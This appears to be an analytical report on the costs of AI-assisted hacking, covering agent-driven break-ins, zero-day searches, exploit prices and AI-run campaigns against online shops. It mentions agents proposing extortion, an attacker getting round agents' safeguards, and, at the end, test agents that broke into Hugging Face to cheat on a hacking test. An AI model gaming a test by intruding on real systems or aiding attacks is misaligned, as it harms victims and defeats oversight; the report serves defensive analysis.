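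That left the attacker to choose the targets, start the sessions and decide what to do with the results. He got round the agents' safeguards in most cases. He may not have paid for the tokens, because the Claude installation had belonged to a software developer whose server was compromised on 2 February, and its contents were copied two weeks later. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker's files included other stolen Claude installations, so theft was probably his usual way of getting one.

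He ran 1,000 sessions and had 14 known victims, which is about 70 sessions per victim, counting failures and unrelated work. If each session cost $2 in tokens and took five minutes of his attention (both guesses), each break-in would have cost about $140 in tokens and taken six hours of his time. Valuing his time at $10 an hour brings the total to $200, which would pay an American penetration tester for little more than three hours.

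His mistakes are better evidence that he was unskilled than his short instructions, because experienced people also write short instructions when they expect the agent to manage. He ran the agents on somebody else's server, and when the owner discovered the intrusion, they downloaded his entire working directory, including every prompt he had written there, before cleaning up the machine.

OALABS believes he is a young man living in Addis Ababa. In one session he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. In another, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* points out that his hours of activity also matched the working day there.

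The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. The agents had suggested extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing funds directly, but TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that OALABS found no sign of a sale or an attempt to extort the victims. He could have arranged a sale elsewhere without it appearing in these logs.

### Staying hidden and getting paid

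The agents in RAND's test and in the OALABS case supplied most of the skill needed to break in. RAND's challenges ended at the break-in, but the man in Addis Ababa also had to stay hidden and find a buyer, and he seems to have done neither.

Cheap break-ins can increase a careless beginner's risk of being identified, because he can carry out more of them. Suppose, using invented rates, that each break-in gives him a 1 percent chance of being paid and a 5 percent chance of being identified. After 14 break-ins, he has a 13 percent chance of at least one payment and a 51 percent chance of having been identified. After 28, those chances rise to 25 percent and 76 percent. An experienced gang with a 20 percent chance of payment and a 1 percent chance of identification per break-in would, after 14 break-ins, have a 96 percent chance of at least one payment and a 13 percent chance of having been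 identified. With rates like these, the same agent could be worth far more to the gang than to the beginner.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's threat research group Talos of AI logs that attackers left exposed, concludes that prior skill largely determines what an attacker achieves with AI. Beginners got tools that worked but couldn't improve them. One operator, whom Talos believed to be a junior or intermediate security worker, had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a site without a successful login. More capable operators ran whole campaigns unattended and compromised a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

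Talos also found people who were skilled at one part of the business and used AI for the rest. One bulk-mail operator knew how to get messages delivered but not how to write software, and often told the AI little more than "u do it". The system kept breaking, and much of the AI's work was repairing its own earlier changes. Still, he ended up with a mailing operation he probably couldn't have built himself.

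All of these cases come from operators who left their files where someone could find them. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another such case, in which an exposed server revealed more than 900 successful exploits. This kind of research misses attackers who cover their tracks, whatever their technical ability, so it probably makes AI-assisted attackers look more careless than they are, and nobody knows how many beginners have been paid and never caught.

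A model supplier can see some of the operators who don't leave a server open. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further than Talos and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes single operators who each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed several specialists a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what a typical beginner achieves.

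The financially motivated attackers in Anthropic's report also had established ways to make money from stolen data, which the man in Addis Ababa apparently lacked. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, could already extort victims and resell data. One of them ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, even though he was careless enough to expose his server's address and several of his account credentials.

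Instead of learning the missing skill, a beginner might get it from a ransomware group, by becoming an affiliate or by trying to sell the group access to a company. But a newcomer has no reputation and no way to enforce a deal. Even experienced affiliates sometimes go unpaid, as the founder of The Gentlemen did while working as an affiliate of Qilin.

Agents can also do some of the work of staying hidden. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until it went undetected. This reduces one of the advantages of skilled attackers, but the people who designed this system appear to have been professional spies. Evading security software is also a different problem from keeping one's name and home address out of the logs.

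## The price of finding and exploiting unknown flaws

Most of the intruders described so far got in through stolen passwords, configuration mistakes or published vulnerabilities. A company that fixes all of those is still exposed to zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. To use a zero-day, someone has to find it and then build an exploit, a method or program that takes advantage of it. Few people can do this well, and it is the part of an intrusion best suited to heavy spending on computation.

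### Why the search suits computation

An agent looking for flaws in a program can work on a private copy, so it doesn't risk alerting defenders with every attempt, as an agent attacking a company's network does. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers did this. They put each program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. The researchers then started separate agents on different files, beginning with the highest-ranked, and had a final agent check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

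Nobody outside notices when such an attempt fails, so a thousand failures cost only the tokens they use. Because the agents work on different files, they are also less likely to keep finding the same flaw, as several copies of ARTEMIS on one network easily could.

Checking the results is cheap too. Many serious flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, and standard tools detect them as they happen. All 112 such flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser were real. Exploits are even easier to check, because an exploit either gives its user control of the machine or it doesn't. An operator can therefore discard the failures automatically and look only at the successes.

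This works less well for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong people. No tool raises an alarm when that happens, and Carlini and colleagues write that they can't validate such findings nearly as reliably. An attacker also can't make a private copy of most commercial websites, so they have to try their attacks on the live site.

### What people charge

Exploits for complex software used to come mainly from state agencies, other well-funded attackers and top experts, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Google's Chrome browser, for example, runs code from web pages inside two nested barriers, so an attacker usually needs a full chain, a set of flaws that together get through every layer. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security firm XBOW estimates that a Chrome chain used to take a team of four about six to nine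 months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

That is two to three years of labour. It would cost $250,000 to $375,000 at the average salary of an American penetration tester, or $1 million to $1.5 million at the $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind used when estimating the cost of famous attacks. The higher range is probably closer, because most penetration testers couldn't do this work.

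Software makers pay bounties to people who report flaws to them. Brokers also buy exploits, mostly to resell them to governments and other institutions.

| Buyer | What it wants | Published price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Full Chrome chain | Up to $250,000 |
| Apple | Chain comparable to commercial spyware | Up to $2 million, before bonuses |
| Crowdfense, a broker | Chrome chain that needs one click | $2 million to $3 million |
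| Crowdfense | Android chain that needs no click | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | iPhone chain that needs no click | $5 million to $7 million |

The Apple figure comes from the company's October 2025 announcement, which Schneier (2025) quotes in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*. Apple pays the stated reward only if the report includes the whole attack chain. The broker's prices come from TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which notes that flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects a company to the internet, are worth much less.

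Brokers pay more than bounty programs because they don't tell the software's maker about the flaw, so it stays usable. ForkLog puts Google's bounty payments in 2025 at about $17 million, which would buy only two or three iPhone exploit chains at Crowdfense's top price.

However, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes the prices on brokers' lists as offers, not records of sales. These include the $20 million that the broker Operation Zero advertised. A more reliable figure, according to the paper, is the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth reportedly received for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

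Most flaws are worth far less than any of these sums. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), a test of AI agents, used 40 real bounties ranging from $10 to $30,485. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four products that people often confuse, each with its own price: a defect, a building block for an exploit, a full exploit chain, and access to a victim.

If a researcher has a one-in-four chance of earning $250,000, the search is worth at most $62,500 of effort. The fair comparison is therefore between the cost of a whole search by people and the cost of a whole search by agents.

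### The $20,000 search and the $50 run

Anthropic has published the cost of whole searches with Mythos Preview. It also priced two exploits for Linux flaws that were already public.

| Work | Runs | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| Search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
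| Exploit for a known Linux flaw | Not published | Under $1,000 | Success in half a day |
| Exploit for another known Linux flaw | Not published | Under $2,000 | Success in under a day |

The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Finding the flaw meant paying for the whole search, which cost about 400 times as much.

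The price per flaw depends on which findings the buyer can use. If there were 40 findings and all were useful, each cost about $500. If only the most serious one was useful, it cost $20,000, and another search of the same size might find nothing as good. At $20 a run, one success in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true cost per success anywhere from $3,600 to about $790,000. That range is rough because the calculation assumes every run had the same chance of success, although the agents worked on different files.

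The $20,000 would pay an American tester for about eight weeks. An ordinary tester would be very unlikely to find several dozen unknown flaws in OpenBSD in that time, given that specialists had missed one of them for 27 years. The agents were almost certainly cheaper, though no human team took the same test.

The old OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, not break into it, so a broker wouldn't pay millions for it. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, compares the $20 attempts with Crowdfense's $7 million price for an iPhone exploit chain and concludes that the gap between cost and price has widened at the top of the market, but those are different products.

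The two exploit prices also cover only successes picked in hindsight. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 as promising and exploited more than half of them, and the researchers chose two of those successes to describe. If failures cost about as much as successes, the cost per success is up to twice the published figures, or at most $2,000 to $4,000.

Carlini and colleagues say a skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for each such exploit. A week's work costs $2,400 at $60 an hour, or $9,600 at the Google specialist's rate of $240. The agent may therefore cost only a little less than someone on an ordinary wage who can do the job in a week, but it finishes within a day, and its operator can start 40 agents at once.

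After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but hadn't managed to exploit any of them. Assuming that each scan cost $20 and included a serious attempt at an exploit, 3,000 scans would have cost Anthropic $60,000 without a success. A successful exploit would then probably cost at least $20,000, and perhaps far more.

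The token cost does not include what Anthropic paid people to check its most serious findings before reporting them. An attacker can skip most of this checking, since one working exploit is enough.

### A jump in exploitation, and perhaps not in discovery

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

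Anthropic's Firefox test gives a rough idea of how much that jump lowered the cost of an exploit. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. If both had the same number of attempts, and each attempt with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much, a working exploit would still have cost about a ninth as much. The test left out the browser's outer barrier, so these exploits weren't full chains. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them more than its ability to find flaws.

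It is much less clear that Mythos Preview made flaws cheaper to find. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, enough for 5,000 searches at the price of the OpenBSD one. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

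Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an experienced researcher with early access to the model, who said AI had been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years". Epoch AI cites the case of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

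The curl result may mean that the earlier tools were as good as Mythos Preview, or that few flaws were left to find. In either case, the price of the next flaw depends on how much others have already spent searching the same code. Unknown flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software, are at the other extreme. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an AI system that finds them for about $20 each, compared with the estimated $500 for an OpenBSD finding.

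### Flaws in websites for under $10

Irregular and Wiz compared the agents' costs with real bounties. They based each of their ten web challenges on a flaw in a real company's systems, and the models solved nine. Irregular lists the bounties for seven of those nine, which ranged from $2,000 to $27,500 and totaled $80,300. By Irregular's figures, which include the cost of failed runs, an attacker would expect to pay less than $34 to solve all seven.

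This makes the agents look more than 2,300 times cheaper than the bounties, but the challenges were much easier than real bounty hunting. In the main test, the organisers gave the agents sites that an experienced tester had already broken into, and finding a flag confirmed each success. When there were no flags, Irregular saw agents report flaws that didn't exist and exaggerate minor ones.

The two companies also asked an agent to work out how someone had broken into a Wiz customer in a real incident. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing, because it kept to the three leads the investigators had given it. A human then searched more widely and found the answer in about five minutes, which would cost $5 at a tester's wage. But the human had watched the agent fail and so knew which approach not to repeat.

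A rough calculation shows how much the missing costs could matter. Suppose that one site in 50 has a valuable flaw, that an agent spends $10 on each site, and that it makes two false reports per site, which cost $15 each to check. One real flaw then costs $500 in tokens and $1,500 in checking. The total of $2,000 equals the smallest of the seven bounties and is far below the largest, so the agent could still make money, but the margin would be much smaller than 2,300 to one. (All these inputs are invented.)

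Evidence from live bounty programmes is limited. The security vendor FireCompass reported in July 2026 that its agents had reached the top three of a leaderboard on the bounty platform HackerOne, for about $5,000 a month in computing. They held that rank only temporarily and in one category, and the $5,000 excludes the cost of the staff who built and supervised them.

### Real phones, databases and browsers

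Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a later test with no planted flaws, in which agents attack current software and physical devices, including phones and routers, with most of their normal defences in place. Each agent has a fixed starting position and goal, such as reading a protected file, but must find its own way there. A hidden value proves that it succeeded. Some challenges instead use older versions with known flaws, so they test exploitation more than discovery. The systems change over time, so Irregular compares models only when they take the same version of the test at the same time.

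In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty can't be very accurate. An operator would also find it hard to know in advance which targets will be cheap to attack. Irregular reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best, so an operator who picks a worse one should expect a lower success rate.

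Irregular didn't publish dollar costs for these runs. It says only that successful runs were substantially cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This comparison again leaves out the cost of failed runs, but GPT-6 Astra also had a higher success rate. If an average attempt cost the same with both models, GPT-6 Astra's cost per solved challenge would be about 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

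GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the elite challenges, but under expert direction it helped build a full Chrome exploit chain, one of the most valuable items on the bounty lists. Dolan-Gavitt built the chain in six days in August, using agents that ran the public version of the model. The Hacker News reports that the AI charges were about $40,000 and that Google paid XBOW its top reward of $250,000. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit, while XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to combine.

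Six days of a specialist's time at $500,000 a year adds about $11,500, bringing the total to roughly $52,000. At the same salary, the old method would have cost 19 to 29 times as much.

But the six days followed months of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. XBOW hasn't released the cost of that chain. If it used tokens at the same daily rate as the second, it cost about $400,000, more than the reward. The rate was probably lower, but the $52,000 is the cost of a second chain for a team that already knew how to build one. The estimate of the old cost comes from Dolan-Gavitt himself, and XBOW sells AI security testing.

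A seller who went to a broker instead couldn't count on the full $2 million to $3 million either. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that exploits for popular software are losing value because buyers pay for exclusive knowledge, and someone else's AI may soon find the same flaw. If an exploit is worth $250,000 a month to its buyer, for example, and its expected life falls from 12 months to three, its value falls from $3 million to $750,000. XBOW's chain almost failed because Google already knew about one of its flaws, but the researchers had a spare ready.

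### What it is worth to know where to look

Suppose that a flaw is in one of *F* files, that a run on one file costs *c*, and that a run on the right file finds the flaw with probability *p*. Running once on every file costs *Fc*, and finding the flaw takes 1/*p* such passes on average, so the search costs about *Fc*/*p*. Someone who knows the right file pays about *c*/*p*, which is *F* times less. If a ranking places that file in the top tenth, searching only those files costs about a tenth as much as searching every file.

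A tip therefore helps most in large programs, which matters when judging claims that small, cheap models are as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already selected is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. In a program with 1,000 files, a model that raises a false alarm on 5 percent of files would produce about 50 false reports. Checking them at $15 each would cost $750, while the scan itself might cost only a few dollars.

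Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may be better at discovery mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. With a small model, a person may have to provide that proof.

The hint experiment with ARTEMIS suggested that an expert who can narrow a search may save far more than their wage. For example, a tip that cuts the cost of a $20,000 search to a tenth saves $18,000, enough to pay for 300 hours of an American tester's time.

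Software fixes also give attackers free information about flaws. The changed code shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still vulnerable. An attacker who starts from a fix can skip the search and pay only to develop the exploit, as in Anthropic's two Linux cases. For many attackers, this will be a better deal than looking for zero-days.

Older methods can replace some of the computation done by language models. The security vendor TrendAI tested its own system on a large set of known flaws and solved nearly a third of its cases without any AI. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, did better than hours of AI reasoning on about a quarter of the tasks. TrendAI estimates that trying the older methods first can cut costs by more than half.

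### How fast the price is falling

The most striking figures come from *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It describes a test of seven publicly available models on one critical Chrome flaw that wasn't in their training data. The best earlier model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

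At face value, the price fell by nine tenths in about two months. By the same rule as before, the $350 spent without success suggests that a success with the older model would probably have cost at least $117, so there was very likely a real improvement on this flaw. But this is only one flaw, and Xint chose it. Xint gives the headline prices without success rates, so $4.24 could be another lucky run. It also doesn't say how closely it had pointed the models at the right code, which could easily change the price by a factor of ten or more. The speed of the fall is uncertain too, because Xint dates the failure both to May and to "eight months ago".

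No independent organisation seems to have published a comparable series for real flaws. AISI's time horizons and Epoch AI's index measure what models can do, but not the price of a fixed piece of work. Irregular's series of assessments comes closest, although it produced the latest one with OpenAI. Its cost per success stayed level or rose slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and then successful runs became much cheaper with GPT-6 Astra. On that evidence, prices fall in uneven jumps when better models arrive, and an attacker who expects Xint's rate to continue could wait a long time for the next drop.

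## One operator, 1,200 targets: a criminal campaign at about $50 a breach

An intruder who will accept any online shop as a victim can send AI agents to a thousand shops and keep whatever the agents get into, so they don't need an unknown flaw in Chrome. Reuters' *How one hacker broke into more than 100 company websites using AI* (2026) describes an operator who did roughly that, and Claims Journal's reprint, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), gives the numbers. Starting on 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to attack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. By comparison, the low-skilled attacker that Help Net Security reported on in June had 14 known victims.

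The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents appeared to run on both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. The researcher who found the campaign estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in.

### Unlocked control panels

That researcher, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, could watch because the operator had left the controls open to anyone. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program that takes a starting point and a goal, coordinates several agents and shows their progress on a web page. After another company, Gambit Security, reported in September that it had found Cairn on a criminal's server, Fagerland searched the internet for more copies and found over 20 unprotected control panels that looked malicious (*Inside Cairn*,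 Snorre, 2026).

He attributes 14 of the panels, with over 1,100 attack projects in total, to a single actor, but he also calls that actor a group, so the "one hacker" in the headlines could be several people. The actor had also automated much of the target selection. A typical task covered shops in four countries, and software had already checked that each shop took orders.

NorForge didn't name the victims, but Reuters identified some of them from the Cairn records. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had hit a standalone site that held only product-support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that an outside vendor ran for it. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins,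 and the other victims in the records didn't reply. A well-known company's appearance in the records evidently doesn't mean that the agents reached anything important inside it.

### Four dollars a target

The published totals give the cost per target, the success rate and the cost per success:

- $5,000/1,200 = $4.17 per target
- 100/1,200 = 8.3 percent
- $4.17/0.083 = $50 per breach

NorForge seems to have calculated the $50 from slightly different, round numbers. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge estimated a cost of about $5 per project, including failed and interrupted ones, and a success rate of about 10 percent. Dividing $5 by the 8.3 percent success rate gives $60, and dividing $4.17 by 10 percent gives $42.

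With 1,200 targets, luck has little effect on the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 10 percent, far narrower than AISI could get from ten runs on a cyber range.

The $50 is an average from mostly a first pass, with roughly one project per site. The 1,100 or so sites that weren't breached are probably harder targets than the 100 that were, so a second pass over them would cost more per breach. A criminal who wanted to breach Deere in particular could not have counted on doing it for $50.

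Experts disagree about how impressive this was. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the agents' solutions were "not script kiddie stuff" (a script kiddie is someone who runs other people's hacking tools without understanding them). In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they looked for related systems and got in through one after hours of trial and error. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, stresses the failure rate of about 90 percent and calls the method very inefficient and relatively expensive. He thinks most of the flaws were basic ones that developers should have prevented years ago.

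They may both be right, since a campaign against 1,200 sites needs only a few ingenious break-ins among many easy ones. But each attempt on a company cost $4.17, so "relatively expensive" makes sense only in comparison with what a competent hacker with good tools would have spent.

Sanabria also recalls the 2016 Uber breach. The intruders had over 100,000 working logins but had used only one set besides Uber's when the police caught them. At $4.17 a target, agents could have tried another thousand for about $4,000.

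### Twenty-three hours of whose time?

The 23 hours of agent time don't show how long a person would have taken. An agent can spend hours waiting for slow websites or trying things an experienced person would skip. A good intruder might have needed two hours for the same site, and a poor one might never have got in. It is therefore misleading to price the 23 hours at the American wage of $60 an hour, which gives $1,380, and conclude that human work would cost 28 times as much as the agents.

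It is more useful to ask how much human time the agents' budget would buy:

| Hourly cost of a person | Cost of 23 hours | Time that $50 buys | Time that $4.17 buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 (American tester) | $1,380 | 50 minutes | 4 minutes |
| $23 (dark-web adverts) | $529 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| $10 (Conti average) | $230 | 5 hours | 25 minutes |

The last column matters most, because a human attacker would fail on many sites too. A person paid $23 an hour, with the same success rate, would have to finish each shop in 11 minutes to match the agents' cost per breach. People can do better by choosing their targets well. Suppose a skilled intruder rejects most shops at a glance, spends four hours on each promising one and gets into half of those. At the same wage, each breach would cost $184, more than three times what it cost with the agents.

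Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cites the $50 figure in Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, and says agents that work at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers" fundamentally change the economics. The calculation above supports the claim of lower cost for shops like these, but nobody timed people on the same sites, so the size of the fraction is unknown.

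The gain in volume is easier to see. The agents tried an average of 57 sites a day for three weeks. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, about 55 attempts were running at any moment. A gang would need a large staff to do this, but the operator apparently did it with some servers and a few sentences of instructions.

### Buying access instead

A criminal can also buy access from a broker, who breaks into companies and sells the way in. In past years, brokers have mostly asked between about $500 and $3,000 for access to an ordinary company's network. That range is rough and may be out of date, but at face value it makes using the agents 10 to 60 times cheaper than buying access.

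But the two products differ a lot. A broker usually sells access to a company's internal network, and the buyer can choose a victim by country, industry and revenue. The agents gained control of some websites, and a few of those, like SharkNinja's support site, may give no further access. If only one breach in ten gave access to an internal network (an invented figure), each useful breach would cost $500, the same as the cheapest access on the market. A broker's customer would also get that access at once, without running 120 attempts.

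The operator could also sell access as a broker. On the same assumption, the campaign would produce ten saleable entries for $5,000, worth $5,000 to $30,000 at those asking prices. The operator would break even at the bottom of the range and make a decent profit at the top, provided buyers existed and paid. If many people did this, the extra supply would presumably push prices down.

### How firm is the $50?

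Fagerland could see the projects but not what they cost. Radar Digital reports that NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token consumption and acknowledged considerable uncertainty.

The mix of models is probably the largest source of error. At the prices AISI used for its cyber ranges, $4.17 would buy about 350 million tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro but only 5 million from Claude Opus. Moving a tenth of the tokens from DeepSeek to Opus would raise the bill about eightfold, so an average of $4.17 per target is plausible only if DeepSeek, or an equally cheap model, processed nearly all the tokens.

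The operator may also have paid much less than the list price of the tokens. People often use Claude Code on a flat monthly subscription, and the man in Addis Ababa used someone else's installations.

The number of successes is uncertain too. Different groups on the panels had different criteria for a finished job, and some of the successes are based on the agents' own reports. NorForge checked examples directly and found that the agents had got in. But ARTEMIS, the agent on Stanford's network, submitted many false reports. If a quarter of these 100 successes were also false, the cost per breach would be $67.

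Besides paying for tokens, the operator had to set up the software, build the target list, rent servers and replace whatever stopped working. If we guess that 14 servers cost $50 each and that the operator put in 80 hours of work, which a gang could have bought for $23 an hour, these overheads add $2,540. That is about $25 per breach, which brings the total to about $75. With ten victims instead of 100, the same overheads would have added $254 per breach, so the low price depends on the scale of the campaign as well as on cheap tokens.

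None of this makes $50 a bad estimate, though a true figure of $20 or $200 wouldn't be surprising.

### A bill that someone could read

The campaign Gambit Security found in September has better cost data, because Gambit recovered the operator's server. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a financially motivated operator who used three open-source agent programs, including Cairn, against hundreds of online retailers. An account record from 25 August showed the operator had paid $7,005.71 for models over the previous month. The attacks continued for another three weeks, with roughly twice as many model calls per day, and Gambit estimates the total at $12,000 to $18,000.

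Sela's headline figure is the cost of a scan for weaknesses, not of a break-in, and many scans lead to nothing. It comes from the operator's own review of 101 completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each and $25.46 on average. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) correctly gives the price per scan.

The cost per victim can still be roughly estimated. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Reuters puts the number of companies at 25. If the operator spent the $5,000 to $11,000 of those last three weeks evenly, the six days cost $1,400 to $3,100, or $53 to $116 per compromised company. If every target had also been through a separate $25 scan in August, that would add as much as $99 per victim.

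The cost based on an actual account balance is therefore of the same order as NorForge's estimate. The same operator might have run both campaigns. Both involved Cairn, instructions in Chinese and online shops, and NorForge's campaign began three days after Gambit published its report. This is only a guess, but if it is right, both figures reflect one person's habits, and other criminals' costs could differ more than these two do.

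The price also depends heavily on what counts as a victim:

| What the money bought in Gambit's September case | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| One completed scan | $25 |
| One company compromised to some degree | $53 to $116 |
| One company that lost a known haul of card data | $6,000 to $9,000 |
| One stolen card record | 2 to 3 cents |

The last two rows divide the campaign's total estimated cost by two, the number of companies found to have suffered large thefts. Together they lost at least 600,000 unexpired card records. The rows overstate the cost per large theft if there were other large thefts that Gambit didn't find, which Gambit thinks is likely.

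The server also shows how little human work the campaign took. Over 260 sessions, the operator typed 1,951 prompts to the agent that directed the other two. At two minutes a prompt (another guess), that is 65 hours of work. At $23 an hour, it would have cost about $1,500, roughly a tenth of the token bill.

About a quarter of the projects that week succeeded, three times the rate in NorForge's case. This may be partly because the operator used some of the scans to decide where to attack, and so made fewer long attempts on hopeless targets. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes another campaign with Cairn, in which Chinese-speaking attackers got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. The targets and definitions of success differ so much that these rates are a poor guide to which operator was better.

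The cost per victim can't be calculated for Gambit's August case, in which Russian-speaking extortionists used Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes Cursor as speeding up parts of the hackers' work, so the total would have to include their own hours, which could easily have cost more than the tokens.

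### From a breach to a profit

Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, left the 100 companies in NorForge's case. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later. The $5,000 spent on the campaign is a loss until that happens.

It wouldn't take much card theft to recover the $50 or so spent on a breach. One common way to profit from a hacked shop is a skimmer, code that copies customers' card details as they pay. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* counts more than 10,500 skimmer infections active that year, which compromised over 23 million transactions, or about 2,200 each. At that average, a $50 breach pays for itself if the thief clears 2.3 cents per transaction. If only one breach in ten leads to a working skimmer, the thief needs 23 cents. The infected shops probably include a few very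 large ones and many tiny ones, so most infections would bring in less than the average.

Turning a breach into money still takes work. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator whose exposed server revealed more than 900 successful exploits, and who then had to sort the victims and check the stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that in November an operator aimed agents at 26 payment and affiliate companies and took the card numbers from three of them. At $3 a target, the attempts cost about $78, or $26 for each company that lost cards. But only 400,250 of the cards were unexpired, and only 184,965 of the 737,793 came with security codes. SOCRadar, the security firm that found the operator's server, hadn't seen any of the cards for sale.

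Anyone who finds an operator's servers can warn the victims, and each victim that cleans up removes access the operator has already paid for. NorForge and Reuters have been notifying victims, and Gambit contacted many of the companies in its September case. Sanabria adds that other criminals can open an unprotected panel as easily as a researcher can, and take whatever the agents have found.

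## When compute is not the limit: the Hugging Face intrusion and what still constrains an attacker

The operators who attacked online shops spent a few dollars on each target and gave up on most of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Nobody was weighing the cost of each attempt, and this is the closest known case to an attacker with unlimited computation.

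### The intrusion

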